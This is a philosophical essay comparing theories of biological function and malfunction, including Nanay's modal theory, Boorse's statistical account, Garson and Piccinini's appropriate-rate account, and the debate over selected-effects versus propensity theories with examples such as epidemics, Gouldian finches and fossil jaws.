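The comparison between worlds excludes many useless functions. Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle, and in some possible world he is an Olympic swimmer who owes his success to it. But in much closer worlds he paddles with it and gains nothing, so paddling isn't its function. Nanay accepts that paddling might be a function of Michael Phelps's feet.

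On Nanay's theory, how close a possible world has to be depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know what eyes are for in a dark bedroom, we should consider worlds in which the light is on, but we probably shouldn't if all light had vanished from the universe. Marc Artiga concludes, in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, that the property Nanay defines isn't the one scientists usually attribute when they say something has a function. Our interests can affect which of the pancreas's functions we mention, but on Nanay's theory they can also affect which functions it has.

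The theory also gives strange results for traits that work well. A mule's heart pumps in the actual world, and no possible world is closer. Mules can't usually reproduce, so unless a mule helps its relatives to breed, the pumping adds nothing to its inclusive fitness. Pumping is then not a function of its heart by Nanay's definition. He could avoid this result by returning to survival, which he mentions in his first version of the definition. He replaced it partly because survival comes later than the activity that promotes it, and other events can intervene.

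Nanay's theory has more difficulty with traits that would be useful if they were slightly different. A sailor with scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, would recover if the sailor's liver made the vitamin. Most mammals' livers do make it, and humans still carry a broken gene for doing so. If we treat the world in which the sailor's liver makes vitamin C as relatively close, then making it is a function of the liver, and the liver is malfunctioning. Boorse can deny this because human livers never make vitamin C. Nanay would have to say that the world is too distant, but a world in which a ruined heart pumps again may be just as distant.

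### Capacities that need help

Some defenders of Cummins deny that malfunction involves a contradiction. A doctor who calls a failing heart curable implies that it can pump efficiently, at least with drugs or surgery. If the doctor also says that the heart can't pump efficiently, this means that it can't do so without such treatment. The two claims are consistent because they concern different capacities to pump, one of which the heart has and the other of which it lacks.

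Let T be the ordinary conditions in which a healthy heart pumps efficiently, such as the arrival of blood and nerve signals. Let C be the condition that the heart muscle is strong enough for the blood pressure it works against. A healthy heart meets C, so it pumps efficiently whenever T holds. A failing heart would pump efficiently if both T and C held.

The same analysis explains the circulation in both patients. If C held in the patient with the failing heart, the heart would pump efficiently, so the blood would carry enough oxygen. The failing heart's limited capacity to pump therefore still explains the body's capacity to move oxygen. So on Cummins's own definition, pumping is the failing heart's function, and the heart malfunctions because it needs more than T to perform that function.

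This explains why doctors care about what a failing heart can't do. A thigh bone can't pump blood either, but making it pump wouldn't complete the explanation of how the circulation works. But we still need a reason for choosing T as the standard. An athlete's heart might pump more efficiently with drugs, but we don't conclude that it is malfunctioning without them. The defenders leave the choice open and suggest it could depend on statistics, evolutionary history, a designer's intentions or human attitudes. They have shown how Cummins can allow for malfunction, but his account doesn't determine which hearts are malfunctioning.

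### When most lungs fail

Statistics seem the most natural source of a standard for malfunction for someone who doesn't want to rely on history. Neander objected that if norms are statistical, people who are ill stop being ill once enough others have the same disease.

Suppose that a lung disease spreads through a population of 1,000 adults. Healthy lungs can move up to 3 litres of oxygen a minute into the blood, while diseased lungs can move only 0.6 litres, which is enough to keep someone alive in bed but not to let them climb stairs. When only one person has the disease, that person's lungs are far below the norm. When 900 people have it, the average falls to 0.84 litres and the standard deviation is 0.72. If we count lungs as pathological when they are more than two standard deviations below average, the cut-off is now −0.6 litres. Lungs cannot move a negative amount of oxygen, so by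 this criterion none of them are pathological.

Moving oxygen is still the normal function of lungs in this population, because even the diseased ones do it. But suppose the disease stops the lungs completely, and the 900 patients survive because machines add oxygen to their blood. Lungs now typically contribute no oxygen, so on Boorse's theory moving oxygen is no longer their normal function, and the 100 healthy people just have unusual lungs.

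Boorse's clause about environmental causes might let him classify the 900 people as ill if they caught the disease from a virus. It doesn't apply to an inherited disease, though, and it doesn't explain why moving oxygen is still a function of lungs that can't do it.

In 2002 Boorse gave a more general answer, that "some of the species' history must be included in what's species-typical". We could, for example, average over the last 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. If each generation is the same size and lungs otherwise work, one generation in which 90% of lungs fail raises the overall failure rate to only about 0.2%. Failure would become typical only after 223 such generations, or more than 5,000 years. But if we average over only ten generations, it becomes typical after six. Boorse needs a reason for choosing one period over another, much as selected-effects theorists need a reason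 for how recent they require selection to be.

In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that Boorse's theory therefore depends on history. He makes the same charge against Bigelow and Pargetter, because he thinks their idea of a natural habitat refers to a species' past. Boorse's defenders can reply that his definition of "normal" depends on history but his definition of "function" doesn't. This is a fair reading of Boorse, but it limits what he can say about malfunction. A population of accidental doubles would have organs with functions from the first day. If their lungs all failed on the second day, there would be almost no record to judge them by.

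### Stomachs, livers and overdoses

Even in a healthy population, what counts as normal depends on what an organism is doing. Kingma argued in *Paracetamol, poison, and polio* (2010) that this creates a dilemma for Boorse.

Digestion slows during hard exercise because the body sends more blood to the muscles. If we judged stomachs by a single standard at all times, every runner's stomach would count as diseased during a race. We could avoid this by comparing runners only with other runners, but then we should also compare people who have taken an overdose of paracetamol only with each other. Their livers typically fail, so liver failure would count as normal in that situation. Thorell, who summarises the dilemma, adds that people without vitamin C typically get scurvy and that violent blows typically break bones. Comparing people only with others in the same situation would therefore exclude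 some of the clearest examples of disease.

Boorse can't exclude harmful situations if "harmful" means "disease-causing", because he is trying to define disease. Excluding rare situations would be a mistake, since some functions matter only in emergencies. He could exclude situations that make death more likely, but that would exclude deep wounds, and blood that doesn't clot after one is clearly failing to do something it should.

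Hausman tries to solve this problem by arguing that we can compare how efficiently two parts function without knowing what is typical, and that we need statistics only to choose which level of efficiency counts as healthy. On his version of the theory, we make the comparison in a benchmark environment, so we can test the runner's stomach and the damaged liver in the same ordinary conditions. The stomach digests normally once the runner has rested, while the liver still fails after the paracetamol has gone. *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (2021) also answers Kingma by using efficiency, which it treats as a matter of dispositions.

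The table applies this test to four organs. The rates are invented, and 100% is the usual rate for a healthy person at rest.

| Organ | Rate now | Rate after a return to ordinary conditions | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach of a runner | 20% | 100% | Healthy |
| Stomach with lasting damage from a poison | 20% | 20% | Pathological |
| Liver after a paracetamol overdose | 10% | 10% | Pathological |
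| Breathing muscles under the influence of curare | 0% | 100% | Healthy |

Curare, a plant poison that hunters put on darts, stops nerve signals from reaching the muscles, and its victims suffocate. If someone keeps a victim breathing artificially until the poison wears off, the muscles recover completely. The test therefore treats the paralysis like the runner's slow digestion, although doctors would surely regard it as pathological. Being inside the body is not enough to make the curare part of the victim's condition rather than the environment, because the hormones that help slow the runner's digestion are inside the body too.

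Kingma returned to situation-specific disease in a 2016 paper, which *Rethinking Biological Functions* cites for the difficulty of defining malfunction by what an individual trait contributes to a goal. Curare poisoning suggests one reason for the difficulty. The victim's muscles are disposed to contract without the poison and to go limp with it, and we couldn't tell from a full list of their dispositions which of these they are supposed to do.

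### Garson and Piccinini's repair

Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, tried to improve Boorse's theory so that it could answer Kingma. Their version has four clauses:

1. A function is a non-negligible contribution to survival or inclusive fitness, considering only the occasions when the trait contributes at all.
2. The appropriate situations for performing a function are the typical situations in which the trait contributes to survival or inclusive fitness.
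3. An appropriate rate is one that makes an adequate contribution in those situations.
4. A dysfunction is an inability to perform a function at an appropriate rate in appropriate situations.

The theory's answer to epidemics depends mostly on the condition at the end of the first clause, which also gives sperm the function of fertilising eggs. If F means that a sperm fertilises an egg and C means that it contributes to survival or inclusive fitness, the unconditional probability P(F) is tiny, but the conditional probability P(F | C) is very close to 1.

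Dong and Piccinini apply the same reasoning to a pneumonia epidemic. Suppose again that 900 people out of 1,000 have lungs that do nothing, and that machines keep them alive. If F now means that a pair of lungs contributes by moving oxygen into the blood, P(F) has fallen from 1 to 0.1. But of the 100 pairs that contribute to survival, all 100 do so by moving oxygen:

P(F | C) = P(F and C) / P(C) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1

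The lungs that contribute nothing don't affect whether moving oxygen counts as a function of lungs. It is therefore still a function, and by the fourth clause the 900 pairs that can't move oxygen are dysfunctional.

The first clause originally required a "typical" contribution, in a draft that Piccinini announced in *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*. Changing "typical" to "non-negligible" helps with traits that have several functions. For example, if a bee's legs contribute to its survival by walking 95% of the time and by carrying pollen 5% of the time, carrying pollen isn't typical but may well be non-negligible.

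The third clause deals with the milder epidemic, in which diseased lungs could still move 0.6 litres of oxygen a minute. These lungs do contribute to survival, so a standard based on typical rates would still fall as the disease spread. Garson and Piccinini ask instead whether the rate is adequate. *Teleological Functions* describes the proper rate as the rate that suits the organism's goals in the circumstances. People who can't climb stairs or run from danger don't get adequate oxygen, even if the people around them get no more.

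But the meaning of "adequate" is less clear when no organ of a given kind can do enough. A 95-year-old's heart may be too weak to keep its owner alive for long. Boorse can call it normal for that age. Garson and Piccinini could agree by judging adequacy within an age group, but then they need to explain why the heart's rate is adequate when the diseased lungs' rate is not. If they answer that the heart's rate is typical, they bring back the standard that caused the problem with epidemics.

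The second and fourth clauses give sensible answers about the runner and the overdose. Stomachs typically contribute when there is food to digest and the body is at rest, and the runner's stomach can still work properly in those conditions. The damaged liver can't work properly in the situations where livers typically contribute. Livers respond to overdoses in a typical way, but overdoses still don't count as appropriate situations because this response doesn't help anyone survive.

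Curare is still a problem, because whether the victim's breathing muscles are malfunctioning depends on how we describe the situation. If we say only that the victim is lying in a room full of fresh air, this is a typical situation in which breathing muscles contribute, and the victim's muscles are malfunctioning because they can't perform their function in it. If we mention the curare, the situation is no longer appropriate, so the muscles don't count as malfunctioning. Similarly, a runner who ate lunch an hour ago is in a typical situation for digestion unless we mention the running.

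Organizational theorists, who hold that functions help to maintain the system that maintains them, could try to settle this by looking at how the body regulates itself. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, says that malfunction has received less attention in organizational theories than in historical ones. The most influential organizational account, by Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, is a "dual-order" approach that, roughly, judges an organ's work by what the body's regulatory processes require of it. The runner's body slows digestion through its own nerves and hormones, whereas curare stops the victim's muscles from responding to the body's signals. This distinction seems right. But regulation can itself go wrong, as in kidneys that reliably keep an animal's blood at a deadly water level, so we still have to judge the regulatory processes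 by whether they help the organism survive.

### Wombs and the last working lungs

Hundertmark poses a dilemma for Dong and Piccinini, who seem unable to say that lungs keep their function in an epidemic without also saying that wombs have the function of releasing eggs. He adds that if an activity can be the function of a type of trait only if some traits of that type perform it, most of them would suddenly become dysfunctional whenever a better one appeared.

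The 2014 definition gives a better answer than his dilemma suggests. No womb has ever contributed to survival or reproduction by releasing eggs, so the conditional probability of its contributing in that way is 0, and releasing eggs isn't a function of the womb. Suppose that one person in a million is born with eyes that also see ultraviolet light, and benefits from this. Everyone else's eyes still contribute in the usual way, so the probability that an eye which contributes does so by seeing ultraviolet light is only one in a million. This is presumably negligible, so other people's eyes aren't dysfunctional. In an epidemic that leaves only one working pair of lungs in a million, by contrast, the other lungs contribute nothing, so the probability that lungs which contribute do so in the usual way is still 1.

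This works only if the failed lungs do nothing else useful. Real lungs also trap small blood clots before they can reach the brain. Suppose the disease stops lungs from moving oxygen but not from trapping clots, and machines supply the oxygen. All the lungs now contribute to survival, but only one pair in a million does so by moving oxygen. This is the same probability as for the ultraviolet eyes. Garson and Piccinini would have to say either that moving oxygen is no longer a function of lungs or that seeing ultraviolet light is already a function of eyes.

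A selected-effects theorist can distinguish the two cases because selection has favoured lungs for moving oxygen but has not yet favoured eyes for seeing ultraviolet light. Hundertmark and van den Bos (2024) defend a theory of this kind in *Biological functions and dysfunctions*. They argue that functions are selected dispositions, and that a trait is dysfunctional because it lacks the relevant disposition. The same approach works for Kingma's cases. Selection probably favoured bodies that slowed digestion during exercise, but it didn't favour livers for failing after an overdose.

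If the disease destroys every pair of lungs, including their ability to trap clots, P(C) is 0 and the conditional probability is undefined. Dong and Piccinini seem to avoid this by replacing the probability with a counterfactual. They say even in an epidemic, if lungs were to contribute to an organism's goals, they would do so by moving oxygen. They also say we should look at well-functioning lungs in appropriate conditions, and that these don't include epidemics. But if we must know which lungs function well to identify their function, the definition is circular. And unless we limit what we may imagine, the counterfactual also allows the womb to have the function of releasing eggs.

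Nanay's relatively close worlds could provide this limit. Lungs full of fluid would work again if drained, whereas a womb would need ovarian tissue to release eggs. This supports the natural judgement that only the lungs are malfunctioning. The limit doesn't help if everyone inherits lungs without air sacs, because those lungs would need as much rebuilding as the womb.

The forward-looking theories can therefore account for most ordinary malfunctions, but they have different drawbacks. Boorse can account for epidemics if he judges what is typical over a long enough period, though his standard for malfunction then depends on history. Garson and Piccinini don't need history as long as some lungs still work and enough of the lungs that contribute do so by moving oxygen, but they have to decide how to describe situations and what counts as an adequate rate. Nanay's theory covers a single ruined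 heart with no healthy ones to compare it with, but it makes the heart's functions depend partly on what we want to explain. Bigelow and Pargetter don't provide a standard for the type, so they would have to adopt one from another theory.

None of these theories easily implies, without appealing to history, that lungs are still for breathing once every pair has failed beyond repair. Denying that they are is clearly wrong on the day after the disaster. But if people somehow lived without working lungs for 100,000 years, biologists would probably describe what remained of the lungs as functionless rather than broken, as they do the eyes of cave fish. A selected-effects theorist who counts only recent selection would eventually agree.

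## Whether a present disposition can explain why a trait exists

History seems to matter to explanation as well as to malfunction. When biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, they seem to be explaining how zebras came to have them. The stripes' present disposition to deter flies can't have caused zebras to have them. Bigelow and Pargetter nevertheless argue that functions explain more on their theory than on the selected-effects account.

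### The comparison with fitness

Their argument starts from an old complaint about Darwin. If natural selection is the survival of the fittest, and the fittest are those that survive, then the principle means only that the survivors survive. It would be true whatever happened, so it couldn't explain anything.

The standard reply is that fitness is a propensity. Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* (1995), illustrates this with identical twins living in the same environment. One dies by chance before it can reproduce, and the other survives and reproduces. If fitness were actual reproductive success, the second twin would have been fitter, but its fitness couldn't explain its success because the two would be the same thing. If fitness is a propensity, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. When two animals differ in fitness, the difference can explain why one leaves more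 offspring, just as a glass's fragility can explain why it broke when someone dropped it.

Bigelow and Pargetter think the selected-effects account repeats the mistake. On that account, pumping is the heart's function because it helped hearts persist. Saying that hearts persisted because of their function would then mean that they persisted because pumping helped them persist. On the propensity theory, the heart had its function before it had helped anyone survive, so the function can explain the survival.

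This charge is only partly fair. Sunburn comes from the sun by definition, but a doctor who says that a patient's red skin is sunburn has still explained the redness. Similarly, a selected-effects theorist who says that the function of stripes is to deter flies is claiming that flies, rather than lions or the heat, account for the stripes. That claim could be false, so it is informative. The theorist can't say that stripes first spread because of their function, since at first they had none. But the theorist can give the same causal account by saying that stripes spread because they deterred flies, which later became their function.

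Bigelow and Pargetter add that a propensity can act as a cause, whereas having a certain origin has little causal effect by itself. This is right about what hearts do now, since two hearts with the same structure pump equally well whatever their ancestry. But selected-effects theorists cite a heart's ancestry to explain why the heart is there, not how it pumps.

### Why male primates are large

Mitchell makes this objection with an example from primates, whose males are often larger than the females. Darwin thought this was because large males had won more contests for mates. The biologist Selander suggested in 1972 that the difference in size let the two sexes eat different foods. Clutton-Brock and Harvey tested both ideas in 1977 by comparing species. The difference should appear in monogamous species, where males and females feed together, if food is the reason, and in polygamous species,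 where a winner gets many mates and a loser none, if fighting is. They found it in the polygamous species, which supports Darwin's explanation.

Suppose that the function of large size is to win contests for mates. On the selected-effects account, this function explains why males are large, because large males won contests in the past and passed on their size. On the propensity theory, Mitchell says, it explains why a large male reproduces more successfully than a small one. She concludes that the theories answer different questions and don't compete, and that arguing about which question matters more is fruitless.

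An example from anthropology shows how easily people confuse the two questions. The Maring people of Papua New Guinea had a ritual cycle of pig feasts, wars and truces. The winners of a war sometimes took the losers' land, and in the 1970s the anthropologist Andrew Vayda assumed that this benefit helped to explain the wars. By 1989, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, he had decided that this inference was a fallacy. A benefit explains a practice only if some mechanism, such as intention or natural selection, connects the two. He looked for such a mechanism and found that land was short in the 1950s and that people had consciously acted on the shortage.

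A disposition can be part of such a mechanism if it existed early enough. Bigelow and Pargetter say that a trait favoured by selection has been serving its function "all along", so on their view large size already had its function in the ancestors of today's males. Suppose that sons inherit their father's size, and that large males leave 10% more sons on average than small ones. The ratio of large males to small ones grows by 10% in each generation. If 1% of males are large at the start, 99% will be large after 97 generations. The disposition to win contests explains each increase, and the increases together explain why males are now large.

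A function in Bigelow and Pargetter's sense can explain why a trait exists, as long as the trait gave earlier generations the same advantage and their offspring inherited it. But a trait's present disposition doesn't guarantee that history. For example, all the monkeys on an island might descend from a few large castaways. If large size would help a male there win contests, it has that function on the propensity theory, but the monkeys are large because the castaways happened to be. The selected-effects account includes the history in its definition of function, so we can infer from a trait's function why the trait is there. However, someone who has studied only living monkeys may not know what the trait's function is.

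Mitchell is therefore right that a present disposition isn't enough to explain why a trait exists, but this doesn't show that the theories never compete. Bigelow and Pargetter say that a new trait may survive because it has a function, and selected-effects theorists deny this. The two sides could avoid this disagreement only by accepting that "function" has two senses, which is roughly what Mitchell recommends.

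### A world five minutes old

Bigelow and Pargetter ask us to imagine a world with the same laws and contents as ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Nothing in that world evolved, and nobody designed its nutcrackers. If functions depend on past selection or past plans, its hearts and nutcrackers have no function. Bigelow and Pargetter find this hard to believe, since they don't think our idea of a heart's function depends on how hearts came about.

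Millikan discusses a smaller case, the accidental double of one person, and compares the double's apparent heart to fool's gold. The same comparison would apply to apparent hearts in the five-minute-old world. In our world, she says, anything with dispositions as impressive as a heart's has had the right history, so the dispositions are a reliable sign of a function. But she thinks they don't give a thing its function, just as turning litmus paper red doesn't make something an acid.

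The comparison with fool's gold is weaker than it looks. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing a sample, because the two contain different elements, but nobody could tell the new world's hearts from ours that way. A meteorite would be a better comparison, because a stone that formed on Earth isn't a meteorite even if it matches one atom for atom. This shows that a scientific category can depend on history, but it doesn't show that function is such a category.

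Mitchell defends the selected-effects account, but she thinks Millikan's answer begs the question, because anyone persuaded by the double will say that Millikan is the one making the mistake. She thinks intuitions about imaginary worlds are poor grounds for choosing a theory of explanation, whichever side they support. If intuitions matter at all, she says, they should be about our own world. She cites the evolutionary biologist George Williams, who wrote in 1966 that we shouldn't call an effect a function unless it clearly arose by design rather than by chance. By design, he meant natural selection.

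In the imaginary world, physiological explanations would be as good as they are here. A doctor could still explain why a patient had fainted by saying that the heart was pumping too weakly. But evolutionary biologists would have to give up most of their explanations. It would be false, for example, that male baboons were large because their ancestors had won fights, since there were no ancestors. This supports Mitchell's distinction between two questions, but it doesn't tell us which of them a theory of function should answer.

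### Monarchs and viceroys

Mitchell offers monarch and viceroy butterflies as a real case of doubles. Monarchs taste bad because their caterpillars feed on milkweed and store its chemicals. She thinks we need the history of the two colour patterns to distinguish the monarch's function of warning birds from the viceroy's function of deceiving them.

Her argument assumes that viceroys are good to eat, but David Ritland and Lincoln Brower had reported in 1991 that viceroys are distasteful to birds as well. If so, a viceroy's colours are at least partly an honest warning, and each species may benefit when birds learn to avoid the other. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry. Viceroys may also have been distasteful while their pattern was evolving, in which case a selected-effects theorist should say that both species' patterns have the function of warning. The example would then no longer show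 that traits with similar effects can have different functions.

The argument would still fail if it used a mimic that really is harmless, such as a hoverfly that looks like a wasp. The hoverfly's stripes depend on wasps for their effect, so their disposition already differs from that of a wasp's stripes.

Mitchell suggests that a more convincing case would involve two identical structures, one that spread because it was useful and another that spread only because its gene lay close to a useful gene on the same chromosome. She knows of no actual pair similar enough. If biologists found one, and both structures were now useful, they would have the same function under the propensity theory. Under the selected-effects account, the second structure would have no function until selection began to maintain it because it was useful. But this case would be much like the accidental double on a smaller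 scale, and people who disagree about the double would probably disagree about this too.

### Traits that succeed only when rare

So far the selected-effects account has seemed better at explaining why traits exist. In 2022 Christie, Brusse and colleagues argued in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* that it often fails to explain this. Their article drew eight commentaries, according to Matthewson and Lean's *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*.

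Christie and colleagues accept that the selected-effects account works in simple cases. If a striped zebra appears among plain ones, flies bite it less, and its descendants gradually replace the others, then the function of stripes explains why zebras have them. But suppose that the flies also evolve, and come to prefer whichever pattern is most common among the animals they bite. Stripes now deter flies only because most animals are plain. If stripes became common, the flies would evolve to prefer striped animals. On the selected-effects account, the function of stripes is still only to deter flies. This leaves out the main reason stripes succeed, which is that they are rare. Christie and colleagues don't claim that real zebras evolved this way, but they think that many traits evolved under similar conditions.

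Their real-world example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches have higher testosterone and drive black-headed finches away from nest holes. Black-headed finches fight less and put more effort into raising their young. In the wild, black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one.

Biologists model such cases with the Hawk-Dove game. An aggressive bird takes a nest site worth *V* from a peaceful one, and two peaceful birds share a site equally. Two aggressive birds fight, and the loser pays a cost *C*, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. If a proportion *p* of the birds are aggressive, the average payoffs are:

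- aggressive birds: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- peaceful birds: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. The table uses invented values, *V* = 1 and *C* = 4, so they are equal when one bird in four is aggressive. The payoffs are changes to a bird's usual reproductive success.

| Share of aggressive birds | Average payoff, aggressive | Average payoff, peaceful | Type that increases |
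|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.45 | Aggressive |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 | Neither |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | Peaceful |

The selected effect of the red-headed birds' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nest holes. As Christie and colleagues point out, this doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds have it. The explanation must also include the fact that aggression does worse as it becomes more common. This function doesn't fully explain why there are any red-headed birds, either. In the models Christie and colleagues cite, the red-headed population collapses without black-headed birds because red-headed birds lose too much by fighting one another.

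A changing environment causes a similar problem. Suppose one type of plant has a reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, while a second type has an output of 0.71 in both. If good and bad years are equally common, the first type has the higher average, 0.75. But reproduction compounds, so over one good year and one bad year the first type's numbers are multiplied by 0.5 (1 × 0.5) and the second type's by about 0.504 (0.71 × 0.71). The second type slowly takes over, although it does worse than the first in every good year. Christie and colleagues argue that the selected-effects account makes us look only at the conditions in which the successful trait has an advantage, and that those conditions alone can't explain its success.

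Garson replied that the account was never meant to explain fully how common a trait is. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, agrees that a trait's function only partly explains why an organism has it. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, adds that even in simple cases a full explanation would also have to describe the trait's genetic basis and the alternatives that selection eliminated. He argues that the function is still essential to the explanation, because nobody could understand why there are aggressive finches without knowing that aggression wins nest holes.

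Christie and colleagues also imagine a population that is all red-headed until a few black-headed birds arrive. Aggression then only becomes less common, so they say selection never favoured it and it has no selected effect. Okasha answers that selection can maintain a trait without having made it more common. At the balance point, winning nest holes keeps the aggressive birds from disappearing.

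These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the case for preferring the selected-effects account. Christie and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to partial explanation, and they object that other kinds of function also partially explain why traits exist. An organ's role in keeping its owner alive is relevant to why the organ exists. The sound of the heart is also relevant to a small degree, since stethoscopes have saved lives. Garson's reply also fits poorly with his own description of what biologists do. He writes that functions are often meant to explain the "existence, form, or distribution" of a trait, but the function of aggression leaves the finches' distribution mostly unexplained.

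Okasha responds that the historical account is attractive mainly because it makes functions objective without appealing to a designer or to what is good for the organism, not because it explains why a trait exists. But Bigelow and Pargetter's theory also aims to make functions objective without a designer, and it refers to chances of survival, which are matters of fact. If objectivity matters most, a historical theory has no obvious advantage over theirs.

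The propensity theory has its own difficulty with the finches. When a quarter of the birds are aggressive, aggressive and peaceful birds have the same expected success. Aggression therefore doesn't improve a bird's chances, so it seems to have no function on Bigelow and Pargetter's definition. They could instead compare an aggressive bird that wins nest holes with an equally aggressive bird that doesn't. Aggression would then have a function, but only because we chose the comparison to produce that result.

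Okasha thinks the selected-effects account faces a more serious problem when the mix of types in a population never stabilizes. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and do better than blue-throated males, which defend smaller territories. Blue-throated males do better than yellow-throated males, which look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate. Yellow-throated males do better than orange-throated males. Each type becomes common, loses its advantage and declines, so the proportions keep cycling.

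Okasha's intuition is that these three strategies have no functions, because at any time most males are using a strategy that isn't the best one. The selected-effects account gives each strategy a function, since each has succeeded in the past. If the account also required present usefulness, the functions would appear and disappear as the population cycled. The propensity theory has the same problem if a lizard's natural habitat includes the other males. If we average over a whole cycle instead, each strategy's gains and losses roughly cancel out, and none has a function.

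### Evolution without a particular past

Paul Griffiths, one of Christie's co-authors, had earlier proposed the best-known time limit on selected effects, but he has also argued that physiologists need a forward-looking idea of function. His paper *In what sense does ‘nothing make sense except in the light of evolution’?* begins with an argument of Millikan's. Kangaroos digest grass and also burn in bushfires. Physiologists study a kangaroo's digestive system but not its "combustion system", and Millikan thinks that only the history of selection justifies this choice.

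Griffiths replies that this leads to a regress. To find out why selection favoured kangaroos' stomachs, we have to know how the stomachs of earlier kangaroos helped them survive and reproduce. If we can work that out without knowing why selection had favoured those earlier stomachs, we can do the same for kangaroos alive today. If we can't, we have to look at still earlier kangaroos, and so on without end.

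This is a good objection to the claim that physiologists must know a trait's history before they can study the trait. It is less effective against the selected-effects account as a definition of function. Selected-effects theorists can accept that we first discover what a trait contributes to survival, and still hold that the contribution counts as a function only if selection has favoured it.

Griffiths still thinks that physiologists need evolutionary theory, because organisms do more than stay alive. Males of the small Australian marsupial *Antechinus stuartii* have one mating season, after which their immune systems collapse and they all die. Griffiths says that we can understand the processes that kill them only as part of a strategy that maximises the males' contribution to future generations. He therefore defines biological functioning as whatever contributes to survival and reproduction,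 according to our best current theory of how evolution works. He takes this idea from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished a trait's "survival value" from its evolutionary history. Tinbergen pointed out that even if animals had been created in their present form, we would still have to explain how they survive.

Another of Griffiths's examples is the kakapo, a large flightless parrot from New Zealand. Conservationists gave the birds extra food, and too many of the chicks were male. According to a theory from the 1970s, mothers with plenty of food can gain by producing more of the sex whose reproductive success varies most, usually males. Conservationists used the theory to work out that the extra food was causing the imbalance. Griffiths uses the case to show how biologists can use general evolutionary theory to find functions they had missed.

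The kakapo example may not support a purely forward-looking view. In a population short of females, a daughter may well leave more offspring than a son, so producing extra sons may not have helped the mothers. The extra sons make more sense as the result of a mechanism that was useful in earlier conditions, but that explanation requires an assumption about the kakapo's past, even if we don't know the details.

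Griffiths considers a similar objection, that biologists have to study animals in their natural habitat, which can only mean the habitat in which they evolved. He answers that biologists also study species that thrive in new places, such as the cane toad in Australia, and have no special difficulty in saying how their bodies work. He accepts that we usually learn more from a lion on the savannah than from one in a cage, but he thinks this is because animals tend to do badly in new environments and because biologists often also want to ask how a trait evolved. This is a good answer for the cane toad, which does benefit from its traits in Australia, but it is less convincing for the kakapo, whose response to the extra food may have harmed its chances.

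Griffiths compares evolutionary theory to the physics of the planets. Someone who believes the planets came into existence last night can still use physics to predict where they will be tomorrow. But to explain how the planets reached their present positions, we need both physics and their earlier positions. Similarly, a trait's disposition can help to explain why the trait exists only when combined with facts about the organisms that had it earlier.

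## Function where history is unknown or irrelevant

Biologists often assign functions to traits whose history they know almost nothing about, and critics of the selected-effects account treat this as evidence against it. But a trait's history could determine its function even if that history is hard to discover. To show that history is irrelevant, the critics need cases in which people know a trait's history, or know that it has none, and the history or its absence makes no difference to the function.

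### Fossils and brains

In *Function without Purpose* (1994), Ron Amundson and George Lauder defended Cummins's account as a description of how anatomists work, partly because evidence of past selection is hard to get. Fossils are an extreme case. Suppose a palaeontologist finds the lower jaw of an extinct fish. The muscle that closed it attached 2 centimetres from the joint, and the front teeth are 8 centimetres from the joint. The jaw is a lever, so the teeth closed with a quarter of the muscle's force but at four times its speed. This fish could snap at quick prey but probably couldn't crush shells.

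It is much harder to find out whether selection favoured the jaw for its speed. The palaeontologist would have to know how jaws varied among the fish's ancestors, whether offspring inherited the differences, and whether fast-jawed fish left more offspring because of their speed. Bones rarely provide enough evidence to answer these questions or to rule out other explanations, such as that females preferred males with long jaws and the speed was a by-product.

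Ignorance of the past is a problem for the propensity theory too. The bones show how the jaw could move, but the theory also requires that this movement made the fish more likely to survive in its natural habitat, which has also disappeared. Only Cummins's account needs little more than the jaw's mechanics, once the palaeontologist has chosen a capacity to explain.

The same issue arises with brains in living animals. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini says the selection history of a brain mechanism is "typically unknown and possibly unknowable" from the standpoint of cognitive neuroscience.

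An account that doesn't depend on history therefore has a practical advantage, but this doesn't refute a historical theory. A painting is a Rembrandt only if Rembrandt painted it, even if every record of its origin is lost. Experts who can't establish who painted it don't conclude that authorship depends on how the canvas looks now. A selected-effects theorist can likewise say that the fish's jaw had a function that nobody will ever know. Neuroscientists can work without knowing the history because, as Millikan says of hearts, impressive dispositions are a reliable sign of past selection.

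Cases where neuroscientists do know the history are a better test. A region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds strongly to written words in people who can read, and damage to it can leave them struggling to recognise words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection almost certainly hasn't favoured the region for reading. Neuroscientists know this and still describe recognising words as one of its functions.

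Selected-effects theorists could reply that neuroscientists are using the word loosely, but many prefer to say that natural selection isn't the only process that confers functions. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, for example, holds that learning from feedback also confers them, because it preserves features that have good effects. The region would then get its function from each child's reading lessons. This definition still refers to history, but to one person's history over a few years, and machines might have a history of this kind too.

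### Tools, makers and users

A nutcracker seems to get its function from its designer, whose idea of cracking nuts led to the tool. Bigelow and Pargetter call this a representational theory of function and raise two problems for it.

Explaining a tool's functions by its maker's plans faces two problems. The first is that some tools improve much as organisms do. A toolmaker copies a hammer because it drives nails well, without realising that its shape gives it balance, and later makers copy the copies. Giving balance is a function of the shape, although nobody planned it. The second problem is that a plan is about something that doesn't exist yet, and many philosophers hope to use functions to explain how plans can be about things. If they are right, explaining functions by plans would be circular.

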